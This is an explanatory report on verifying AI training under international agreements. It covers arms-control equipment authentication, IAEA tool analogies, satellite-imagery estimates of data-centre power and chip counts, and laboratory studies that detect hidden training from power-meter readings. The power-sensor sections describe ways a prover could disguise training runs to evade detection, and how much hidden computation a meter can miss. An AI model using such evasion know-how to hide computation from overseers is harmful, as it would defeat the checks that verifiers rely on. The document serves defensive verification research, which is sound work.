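*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) gives the standard account of why it is hard for both sides to trust the same equipment. The host wants certification, an examination showing that the equipment reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed, while the inspector wants authentication, which shows that the readings are true. Either is fairly easy to provide alone. Providing both is difficult because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, and whoever examines it last could also alter it.

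The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in December 1990 with a protocol that dealt with this problem step by step. For the hydrodynamic method, the procedure works as follows:

1. The inspecting side lends the host a set of equipment, with electrical diagrams and instructions. The host has 45 days to approve it or to list the parts it will not accept.
2. Before a test, the inspecting side delivers two identical sets in sealed containers. The host picks one for use and adds its own seals.
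3. The host may examine the other set for up to 30 days without the inspectors present.
4. For the sensing cables, the host first mixes the two sets at random into two new ones while the inspectors watch.
5. Each cable passes through an anti-intrusiveness device, which cuts off any signal unrelated to the measurement. The host supplies it from models that both sides have approved, and only the host can trigger it once everyone has left the site.
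6. After the test, the host may examine the used equipment for another 30 days.

The inspecting side supplied both sets, so the host chooses between them. If an inspector hid a transmitter in one set, there would be an even chance of that set going to the host's laboratory. If both sets contained transmitters, the laboratory would be certain to receive one. The protocol also protects the inspectors, who can check their seals before the host removes its own, measure the hole and take rock samples from it. This weakens Cochran's objection that they would have to trust the host about the rock.

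Inspecting a warhead is harder because the measurements are secret. The usual remedy is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures around the detector that lets out only an agreed answer. The detector might measure the exact mass of plutonium in a container, while the inspector sees only a light showing whether the mass is above a threshold. But the barrier also hides the evidence the inspector would need to check that the light is correct. A test with a known sample would help, but the sample would be several kilograms of weapons material, owned by the host and measured in the host's building. A rigged detector could give correct results whenever the host knew a test was under way.

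MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the instrument together, using only components that both understand. The host then certifies several copies. The inspector picks one at random for use and takes at least one other copy home to examine, while joint seals protect the spares. The inspector chooses because the host was the last to handle the copies in private.

The number of copies matters. Suppose the host makes ten and rigs *r* of them, and the inspector examines *m* at home and always recognises a rigged one. The host succeeds only if the copy in use is rigged and every examined copy is sound. The probability of this is

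(r/10) × C(10 − r, m) / C(9, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If the inspector examines one copy, the host does best by rigging five and succeeds 28% of the time. If the inspector examines three, the host does best by rigging two and succeeds 13% of the time. In both cases, the inspector finds a rigged copy about half the time.

These odds depend on the inspector being able to recognise a rigged copy. Choosing copies at random does not help if they all contain the same flaw and the inspector cannot find it. Joint design reduces this risk but does not remove it for modern chips, because nobody can yet reliably check them against their designs.

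MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both governments want the agreement to work, and they describe joint development as only partly demonstrated. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* still calls it a challenge to give host and inspector the same assurance. Princeton Alumni Weekly describes an alternative that avoids recording secret design information. The host loads detectors with the "negative" of the neutron pattern it expects from its warhead, and the inspector randomly chooses which detector to use with a reference warhead and which with the warhead under inspection. A matching warhead fills in the negative and leaves a pattern that reveals nothing about the design.

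### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Some member states develop instruments for it through support programmes, commercial suppliers sell it equipment, and it shares some installed equipment with plant operators. Sharing avoids duplication, but the agency must then make sure that the operator has not altered the data.

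The party that develops an instrument need not be the one that approves it. MacArthur and colleagues describe most IAEA inspections as "inspector-driven": the inspecting side designs, builds and authenticates the equipment before the host can certify it. Such inspections are easier than warhead inspections because ordinary measurements of waste or spent fuel reveal no weapon designs and the host can often see the same readings.

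Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the agency's tools and looked for an AI counterpart to each. The study considers how complex each would be to build, whether states would have to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start. It discusses three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
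|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, company statements, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish more about compute use, incidents and audits | Medium |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of all chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

The IAEA built its open-source database itself. Software adds new material twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting it. Krawec rates an AI version highly because independent researchers could set one up without permission from any state or developer. Voluntary reporting needs the developers' cooperation. Krawec ranks the hardware inventory last because it requires a central body with the power to demand it.

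These ratings are one author's judgement of how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much cheating it would catch. A database of public statements would rarely expose a secret training run, whereas inspectors could check an inventory by counting what it lists. More broadly, Krawec recommends comparing several sources of information, as the IAEA does when it checks states' declarations against its own inspections and open sources. Private researchers could gather the public evidence for this, but only a body with legal authority could compel the declarations.

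### Where the analogy fails

Many of the IAEA's tools measure nuclear material, but a computation leaves no such material behind. Uranium and plutonium are still there if an inspector arrives late. An explosion sends waves through the earth that distant stations record even if the tester doesn't cooperate. When a training run ends, the chips start other work and look the same as before. The prover can keep the model's weights on ordinary storage devices, copy them, or delete them. Shavit's design therefore saves hashes during the run, since a missing record may be impossible to reconstruct later.

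An AI version of Vela would be limited because even better sensors outside a data centre would not distinguish one computation from another the way seismographs can distinguish explosions from earthquakes at a distance. Material inventories have a similar limit when applied to AI. Inspectors can recount chips next year, just as they can reweigh plutonium, but they cannot measure again the operations that those chips performed last month.

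Ownership is the other large difference. In 1988, each government controlled its own bombs, test site and secrets, so it could decide alone what foreign equipment to admit. Most AI hardware belongs to companies. A single data centre may hold a chip maker's designs, a cloud company's software, a developer's weights and customers' data. Each of these firms might demand its own certification before a network tap was installed, and the state would add its own security review.

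Companies would also lack one of the incentives that help treaties work. MacArthur and colleagues expect a host to behave reasonably partly because it will be the inspector on the next visit. A developer under inspection would not inspect its rival in turn, so it would have this incentive only if its government negotiated access to the rival's data centres and shared what it learned.

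## Satellite imagery: from state secret to commercial product, and its use on data centres

A satellite can photograph a data centre without permission from the companies that have a stake in it, any of which could refuse to admit a foreign instrument. For decades only a few governments could take such pictures, and they kept most of them secret. Private companies now sell images sharp enough for a viewer to count the fans on a data centre's cooling equipment, although governments can still restrict who receives them.

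### Watching without permission

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to observe each other's missiles, armed forces and industry. Their arms-control treaties called a state's own remote monitoring systems "national technical means". *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues) explains that the treaties banned interference with these systems but deliberately left the term undefined, which gave both sides some freedom to choose their methods.

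Civilian satellites gained a similar freedom. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prevents states from claiming space as territory, so a satellite may pass over any country. The Soviet bloc and many developing countries wanted a right to review images of their territory before anyone else received them. But the principles the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986 include no such right, according to *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology. A country that knows it has been photographed may buy a copy of the image at the usual price, but it cannot find out who else ordered one.

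### Who paid to develop the technology

Governments paid for the first generations of satellites because nobody else could afford them. Townsend (2021) explains in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* that a satellite had to orbit high enough to avoid atmospheric drag, and at that height it needed large, expensive optics.

The first attempt to turn a public system into a business failed. NASA launched Landsat 1 in 1972, but its images were too coarse for most commercial uses. The Reagan administration had EOSAT, a joint venture of RCA and Hughes Aircraft, run the satellites and sell their data, although several studies had found the market too small. Prices rose steeply, demand fell, and the government did not pay what it had promised. By 1989 sharper French images were outselling Landsat's. The Pentagon then spent $5–6 million on Landsat images during the Gulf War, and in 1992 Congress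 returned the programme to government control.

Private satellites also needed a workable law. A 1984 act let the Secretary of Commerce license them, but also let the Secretary change or withdraw a licence without legal recourse for the owner. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 removed that power. The first company received its licence in 1993, and a year later President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 23 (PDD-23) relaxed the limits on selling sharp images to foreigners. By 1999, according to Issues in Science and Technology, 12 more companies had licences and American investors had put about $1.2 billion into the industry.

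In September 1999, Space Imaging launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to offer one-metre images.

| Year | Satellite or fleet | Smallest detail | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Landsat 1 | 80 m | US government |
| 1986 | SPOT 1 | 10 m | France |
| 1999 | Ikonos | 1 m | Space Imaging |
| 2007 | WorldView-1 | 0.5 m | DigitalGlobe |
| 2014 | WorldView-3 | 0.3 m | DigitalGlobe |
| 2017 | Planet's fleet | 3–5 m, whole Earth daily | Planet |

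The US government kept funding satellite imaging after private investors arrived. In the late 1990s, the US Air Force agreed to pay OrbImage up to $30 million for a sensor that records many narrow bands of colour, and the Office of Naval Research promised another company about $60 million for a satellite. Small, cheap satellites and falling launch prices later made Planet's daily coverage possible. Townsend attributes the fall in prices largely to SpaceX, which in effect received seed funding through a NASA contract.

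The order of events matters for AI verification. Private investors came in after governments had spent decades developing the technology and Congress had made licences secure, and when they expected many customers. Landsat shows the risk of a government handing a system to companies before those customers exist.

### Who kept buying

Investors in the 1990s had to rely on forecasts that put the market in 2000 anywhere from $2 billion to $20 billion. Two decades later, Townsend put the industry's worldwide revenue at only $2.2 billion. Ulrich and colleagues mention investors who use satellite images to count cars in Walmart car parks and monitor crop yields, but the US government was the largest customer.

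The Pentagon's mapping agency spent about $5 million a year on commercial images in the late 1990s. The Secretary of Defense expected spending to rise by almost 800% over five years, which would have meant about $45 million a year. By 2021, a single contract, EnhancedView, was worth $300 million a year to Maxar (now Vantor), or about 14% of the industry's revenue. The WorldView-3 satellite cost nearly $600 million, about two years of payments under that contract.

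The government acted here as an anchor customer, which Landsat had lacked. Several federal agencies used Landsat data, but none needed them enough to defend the programme. Similarly, no agency would properly maintain the seismograph network that Project Vela had helped to build. A satellite company also needs steady income to replace its equipment. WorldView-4 failed a little over two years into an expected ten-year life, and Planet must keep replacing its small satellites because they fly low and lose height quickly.

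### Who could cut the supply

The US government kept some control over commercial satellite images. PDD-23 also introduced shutter control, which lets the government limit what licensed companies photograph or sell when national security or foreign policy requires it. A separate US rule prohibited American companies from collecting or selling images of Israel more detailed than those routinely available from other commercial sources.

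In 2021 Townsend reported that the government had never used shutter control. News organizations would probably have challenged it in court as prior restraint on the press, and customers might have moved to foreign suppliers. Newer licensing rules also exempt an American company from shutter control if a foreign supplier is found to sell comparable images, unless the Secretary of Defense overrules that finding. The Secretary of Commerce could fine a company no more than $10,000 for breaking its licence, but Townsend thought companies were unlikely to ignore an order because they would risk losing future government contracts.

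The US government had other ways to restrict images. During the Gulf War, the United Nations embargoed image sales to Iraq at Washington's urging. The only relevant foreign supplier, France's SPOT, also stopped selling to the media so that Iraq could not get pictures through them. Iraq had lost its reconnaissance flights and found no replacement. Townsend credits the embargo with helping to hide the troop movement that outflanked the Iraqi army.

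In October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to images of Afghanistan from Ikonos, a commercial satellite. It paid about $1.9 million a month and kept the rights for about two months. Space Imaging, the satellite's operator, lost no income, and news organizations had no government order to challenge. Other customers had few other sources of similarly sharp images.

Ukraine lost access in March 2025 for a different reason. Ukrainian users received many of Maxar's images through an American government programme, and the government suspended their accounts when it paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Maxar had no dispute with Ukraine, but the American government paid for the service and could decide who used it. The interruption lasted only days, because the government resumed sharing after talks on 11 March. Ukraine also had radar images from the Finnish company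 ICEYE, to which a Ukrainian charity had bought access in 2022.

The longest and widest restrictions came in 2026, after the United States and Israel began striking Iran at the end of February. In early March, Planet delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within about a week it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Vantor limited who could order or buy images of parts of the region. Both companies told reporters that no government had ordered the restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) reported that Planet had consulted experts inside and outside government and that both companies held US government contracts.

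In early April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked for an "indefinite withholding of imagery". The company applied the restriction to everything taken since 9 March and released pictures only case by case, mainly for urgent needs. This was a request rather than a formal shutter-control order, but Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026) says that companies comply with such directives under their licences to avoid sanctions. Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'* reported that Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation thought the decision would do more to keep the American public uninformed than to affect the fighting.

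Around the beginning of July, Planet reopened access to images of nearly 800 Iranian sites after restricting it for almost four months. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* reported that the release included roughly 250,000 pictures. The Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026), citing the BBC, reported that restrictions remained for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) was still reporting that companies were withholding images of the Middle East war at Washington's request.

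These limits affected arms control as well as journalism. Outside analysts use commercial images to follow Iran's nuclear programme. The restrictions hindered that work, according to a New York Times report summarized in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). Analysts could still use European Space Agency images, but these are less sharp, which makes it harder to identify a destroyed building or the weapon that hit it. Some experts expected customers to turn to Chinese companies. The US government may tighten its control further, since the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

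Governments can try to buy more secure access. In September 2026, Germany gave Planet's German subsidiary a contract worth up to €25 million over five years. The contract gives Germany dedicated satellite capacity and a data platform hosted in Europe, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). But the parent company is based in San Francisco, so while European servers can protect images Germany already has, they may not guarantee new ones during a dispute with the US government.

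The US government also had good reasons to worry about what the images revealed. In January 2020, Planet published same-day pictures of an American base in Iraq that Iranian missiles had hit. The pictures could help Iran improve its aim, but they also showed the public that the damage was limited, which calmed fears of a wider war. An AI agreement that relied on commercial images would have to settle in advance who may withhold them, because a supplier's government could have a strong reason to do so during a security crisis, when the other parties would most want to see them.

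### From cooling fans to megawatts and chips

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has made the most detailed public use of commercial satellite images to study AI data centres. Its analysts first look for sites in company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images. They then confirm that a building is a data centre by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they estimate a data centre's size.

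Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent, so they show when builders clear land and finish roofs. For finer detail, Epoch AI buys images from companies including Vantor and Airbus. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres or better, which the WorldView-3 satellite brought to the commercial market in 2014. Drones sometimes provide video and thermal images that help show whether a site is running.

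Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much computing equipment a site can support. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity depends on the type of unit, its size and its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

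IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than that equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts using standard conversions.

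To get from power to chips, Epoch AI uses

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

Each chip's power is multiplied by an overhead factor, 1.74 for many chip types, to account for the rest of the server and the other computing equipment. At that factor, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips that use 1,000 watts each would hold about 57,500 chips. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, analysts infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

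That inference can greatly change the result. Epoch AI expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By its estimates, Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while its *Huawei Horinger* page implies about 480 for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. An analyst who mistook one kind of chip for the other would be wrong by a factor of about 2.5, even with a perfect estimate of the power.

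Permits provide a check on satellite imagery. Data centres in the United States usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates based on different evidence ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

### How accurate and complete the estimates are

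Judging by specifications, the cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, but it has done better in practice. In two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, the estimates were almost exact. In other cases, they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, but this is not an independent test because Epoch AI had used the same reference values to adjust the model. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

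Misreading an image can cause larger errors. Analysts first mistook the air-cooled units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Issues in Science and Technology describes older mistakes, including news reports that misjudged how many reactors were on fire at Chernobyl.

Coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 16 September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and about 44% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 30% to 79%.

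In September, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre by power capacity, with about 946 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) shows that by 6 November the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, and Abilene was third with 824. By the end of November, Colossus 2 was the largest again, with 1,246 megawatts. The record for a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, so a verifier would need new images several times a year.

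Epoch AI publishes its formulas, so outsiders can question them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its model to companies. The Federation adds that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Published formulas have a clear advantage for a treaty, because a rival state could repeat the calculation with its own images.

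### What the images miss

Images do not show how a site divides its chips between training and serving users, or among several companies. It can even be uncertain which company uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the site's user but marks this "speculative".

More accurate estimates of a data centre's size would not show how it is used. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has computing capacity equivalent to 1.475 million H100s. At 40% utilization, the whole site could perform 10^26 operations, California's regulatory threshold, in about 24 hours. If its real capacity were lower by a factor of 1.4, it would need about 33 hours. In either case the site could easily carry out a regulated training run, and only evidence from inside could show whether it had.

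Smaller sites also matter, because a 100-megawatt site could hold about 100,000 H100s and, on the same assumptions as the 50-megawatt example, pass the Californian threshold in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten judged satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, but Epoch AI finds sites below 100 megawatts hard to discover. Both can be right, because recognising a data centre in an image is easier than knowing where to point the satellite.

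Some large data centres also look ordinary from above. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. A prover that wanted to hide its chips might still accept the extra cost, or spread them across several such buildings. The Soviet Union used fake tanks and ships to mislead satellites, but most of the companies that Epoch AI tracks announce their largest projects. Epoch AI's error margins are therefore weak evidence of how well its method would work against deliberate concealment.

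The method also works best in the United States, where outsiders need it least, because permits there are often public and the US government could demand further records. Permit rules vary widely elsewhere. Epoch AI relied on company disclosures as well as images for Huawei's Horinger site, which it puts at 170 megawatts. According to one report, the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI has not confirmed this. Its estimates still allow a rough comparison between China and the United States without Beijing's consent. Ulrich and colleagues argue that private analysts can contribute such evidence, but that only the governments that signed an agreement can decide whether somebody has broken it.

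A private monitor is also subject to its suppliers' restrictions. Planet's 2026 restrictions covered the Gulf states, where companies are building large AI data centres. Buying from both Vantor and Airbus makes Epoch AI less dependent on Washington, but European governments also have controls. Germany requires licensed operators to assess each sale by the quality of the data, the area shown and the customer. If commercial suppliers withheld their images of a region, Sentinel-2 could still show new roofs there, but analysts could no longer count the fans they use to estimate a site's power.

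## Laboratory tests of power sensors

A satellite image can show how much power a data centre is able to draw, while a meter on the supply cable records how much it draws from moment to moment. Three studies from October and November 2026, all with the same lead author, tested what a verifier could learn from power readings. One looked for signs of training in a whole building's power use, another calculated how much hidden computation a power reading can rule out, and the third checked whether a single chip was doing only the work its owner had declared.

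### Why training has a rhythm

The thousands of chips that train one model work in step. Each processes its share of the data, and then they all exchange results before starting the next round, or iteration. The chips draw more power while they compute than while they exchange results. An iteration takes about a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Published measurements suggest that computing takes up 55–80% of each iteration and that power drops by about 30% during the rest. Grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem.

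Power draw follows a less regular pattern during inference, because a server that answers users adds and drops requests at every step.

The rate of training iterations also drifts. Every iteration has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. Temperature changes shift the speed by another 1–2% over a day. A test that looks for one fixed frequency therefore soon loses the signal.

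### Following the rhythm as it drifts

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, solved this problem with a method from passive sonar, which astronomers also use to search for gravitational waves from spinning stars. Their Viterbi tracker, named after the algorithm behind it, works in three steps:

1. It cuts five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
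2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), and compares each one with the frame's median.
3. It looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies and jumps between them as little as possible.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Here N is the number of frames and k_j is the position, from 1 to 23, of the frequency chosen in frame *j*. L is the natural logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the median. Each move to a neighbouring frequency lowers the score by one point.

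Suppose training makes one frequency 20 times as strong as the median, so L is about 3, and the rhythm moves by one position in every frame. A path that follows it scores about 3 − 1 = 2. In one of the study's inference examples, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91, because no frequency stayed strong for long. The algorithm finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without trying each one, by moving through the frames in order and keeping only the best path to each frequency.

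The team had no power readings from a real AI data centre, so they simulated them. They generated 200 five-minute traces of a building in which one training run used 90% of the power available for computing, and another 200 in which inference took its place. Smaller training jobs ran in the background in both cases. They then set the threshold so that 1% of the windows without the large run would trigger the alarm.

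The tracker detected every training window when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of them when it drifted most. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of windows with no drift, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with moderate drift.

A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection to 32%, because the rises and falls in power then largely cancel out. A meter that filters out fast changes before it takes a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second.

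### What hiding costs the prover

The study also tested eight ways of disguising a training run, at 46 settings in all. It assumed that the prover knew exactly how the detector worked but could not tamper with the meter. The tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of the 46 settings. The most effective disguise the team found, a variant they tested separately, hid 73% of windows.

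This disguise did not slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. A small language model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after the team tuned the training settings to suit the disguise. With a related disguise, it needed 267% more. Nobody knows whether the penalties would be as large for a frontier model, but if they were, a run that normally takes 10^26 FLOP would need between 1.8 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^26. The prover would then have to use more chips or run them for longer, and either would give a verifier more to find.

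Runs were much harder to hide for a day than for five minutes. Against the most effective disguise, a test that combined evidence across time windows caught 44% of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It caught every run that used the higher-overhead disguise within six hours. But nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped this test however long it continued, because they set off hardly more alarms than innocent work does.

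There is some evidence from real hardware that disguising training slows it substantially. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power cable of a single chip and recorded 1,610 traces, 680 of them from attempts to disguise the workload. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the four disguises in that experiment reduced the chip's training speed by between 28% and 69%.

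### Why one alarm proves little

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window and 288 windows in a day, a site that never trained a large model would set off about 2.9 false alarms a day. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database would together set off about 250. If the windows were independent, a site that never trained a large model would have a day without an alarm only about once every 18 days.

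The verifier therefore has to pool the evidence, most simply by counting alarms. Under the same assumption of independence, an innocent site would have ten or more false alarms on fewer than one day in a thousand. A run that the tracker detects in 27% of windows would set off about 78 alarms a day and quickly stand out, but a run detected in only 2% of windows would set off about six, which an innocent site could easily match by chance.

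Kimpson and colleagues used a method that does not require the verifier to decide in advance how long to watch. It compares each window with 5,000 innocent ones and calculates *p*, roughly the share that score at least as high. It then gives the window a weight of 1/(2√p), multiplies the weights together as the day goes on, and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

A window that scores in the top 1% has *p* = 0.01 and multiplies the total by 5. A typical innocent window has *p* = 0.5 and multiplies it by 0.71, so about five typical windows cancel out one suspicious one. Five suspicious windows in a row would trigger an alarm, as would two that each scored higher than all 5,000 innocent examples.

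The design limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms, or 0.15%, which is within the range expected by chance.

The difference matters most when cheating is rare. Suppose one of 100 sites is hiding a run with the most effective disguise. In any five-minute window, the verifier would expect 0.27 true alarms and 0.99 false ones, so about a fifth of the alarms would be correct. Over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would expect 0.87 true alarms and about 0.1 false ones, so about nine in ten would be correct.

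Pooling cannot correct for other work that looks like training, because watching for longer would only make the verifier more confident in the wrong conclusion. In a separate test, the team simulated five workloads that did not train a model, including a repetitive scientific calculation, inference requests arriving at regular intervals and the cycling of a chip's power controller. Three detection rules each labelled at least 97% of these traces as training.

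The verifier could keep a list of harmless rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. But it would need access to the building to compile the list, and the prover might learn what was on it. If the rules allow small training runs, the tracker would detect their rhythms too. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect the site or rerun some of its work, rather than proof of a violation.

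### How much computation a power reading can rule out

Many rules depend on the total number of operations, which the tracker does not measure. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues examined whether a verifier could calculate that number from energy use. The calculation requires knowing the energy per operation, which varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, they measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

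The same reading could therefore come from a small amount of expensive work or a large amount of cheap work. The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, and this leaves room for hidden operations:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × declared operations + overhead] ÷ r_hidden

Here r_max and r_min are the most and least energy that a declared operation could use, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one could use. The overhead term is the uncertainty about how much energy the chip uses for purposes other than computing. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, which sets a second limit.

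Once the verifier has confirmed the declared number format, the declared work uses between 1.10 picojoules (r_min) and 2.19 picojoules (r_max) per operation. A hidden operation uses at least 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts. Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity of 312 trillion operations a second. The range between r_min and r_max then leaves 143 watts unexplained, and the uncertainty in the overhead raises this to 184 watts. That is enough power for about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip runs some number formats faster than the declared one.

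The worst-case limit of 1.16 times the chip's capacity is loose, because the calculation gives the prover the best possible value of every quantity at once, which may be impossible in a real schedule. In the laboratory, the most hidden work the team got past the check was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true limit for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation is also unrealistically low for useful work, because it comes from multiplying zeros. When the team measured parts of a real language model, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. Putting that value into the same formula would reduce the limit from 1.16 to about 0.4. The hidden operations in the laboratory demonstration used almost as little energy as multiplying zeros, so the demonstration does not show that a prover could hide useful training on the same scale.

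Extra information would lower the limit further. If the verifier reran the declared work on its own chips and knew the clock speed of the prover's chips, the limit would fall to 0.34. No available method can reliably establish that clock speed, and without it the limit stays at about 1. Adding the measured energy use of useful work would bring the limit down to 0.071, and a narrower estimate of the overhead would bring it to 0.059.

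Even that may not be enough, because the same fraction applied to the cluster of 50,000 H100s in the first section would leave room for 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the European threshold. The study covers a single chip of one model and gives no formula for a whole building. A power meter therefore seems much better suited to detecting a large training run than to measuring one.

### Checking one chip against its declared work

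A verifier can also ask a narrower question: is a chip doing anything other than its declared work? *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. A coil clamped around the chip's main power cable sensed the current, and an oscilloscope recorded it about 200,000 times a second. The 62 runs produced 23.4 hours of recordings. All the AI runs used a model with 168 million parameters.

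The permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A detector learned what these looked like from one set of recordings and used a second set to calibrate how unusual a signal had to be to trigger an alarm. Kimpson calls the two sets the reference. Neither set included any training, but the detector still flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise.

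Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when it flagged at least three of five successive windows. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds. The disguises were not designed to defeat this detector.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for only about 29 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during text generation, but the test was so short that the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 5,700 an hour across 50,000 chips. Monitoring a large cluster this way would require far fewer false alarms or some way of pooling alarms.

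The detector also depended heavily on two sets of recordings, one that it learned from and one that set its alarm threshold. When both sets left out idle time, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because the verifier can see that something is wrong. When only the set it learned from left out idle time, the detector missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. Recordings contaminated with forbidden work could make it fail just as silently.

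The reference also needs recordings from several days. A reference made from about four minutes of recording on one day flagged 29% of ordinary text generation from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same recording.

These failures mean someone trustworthy has to witness the recording of permitted work and later test the monitor on work known to be forbidden. One such test would have exposed the silent monitor above, which flagged only 0.17% of known training. But other faulty monitors passed the same test and missed disguised training, so the test examples must resemble what the prover might hide.

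The building-level tracker needs similar care because the verifier would have to set its threshold using readings taken when the site is known not to be training. So whoever operates either tool needs some authority over the prover's schedule as well as access to the meter.

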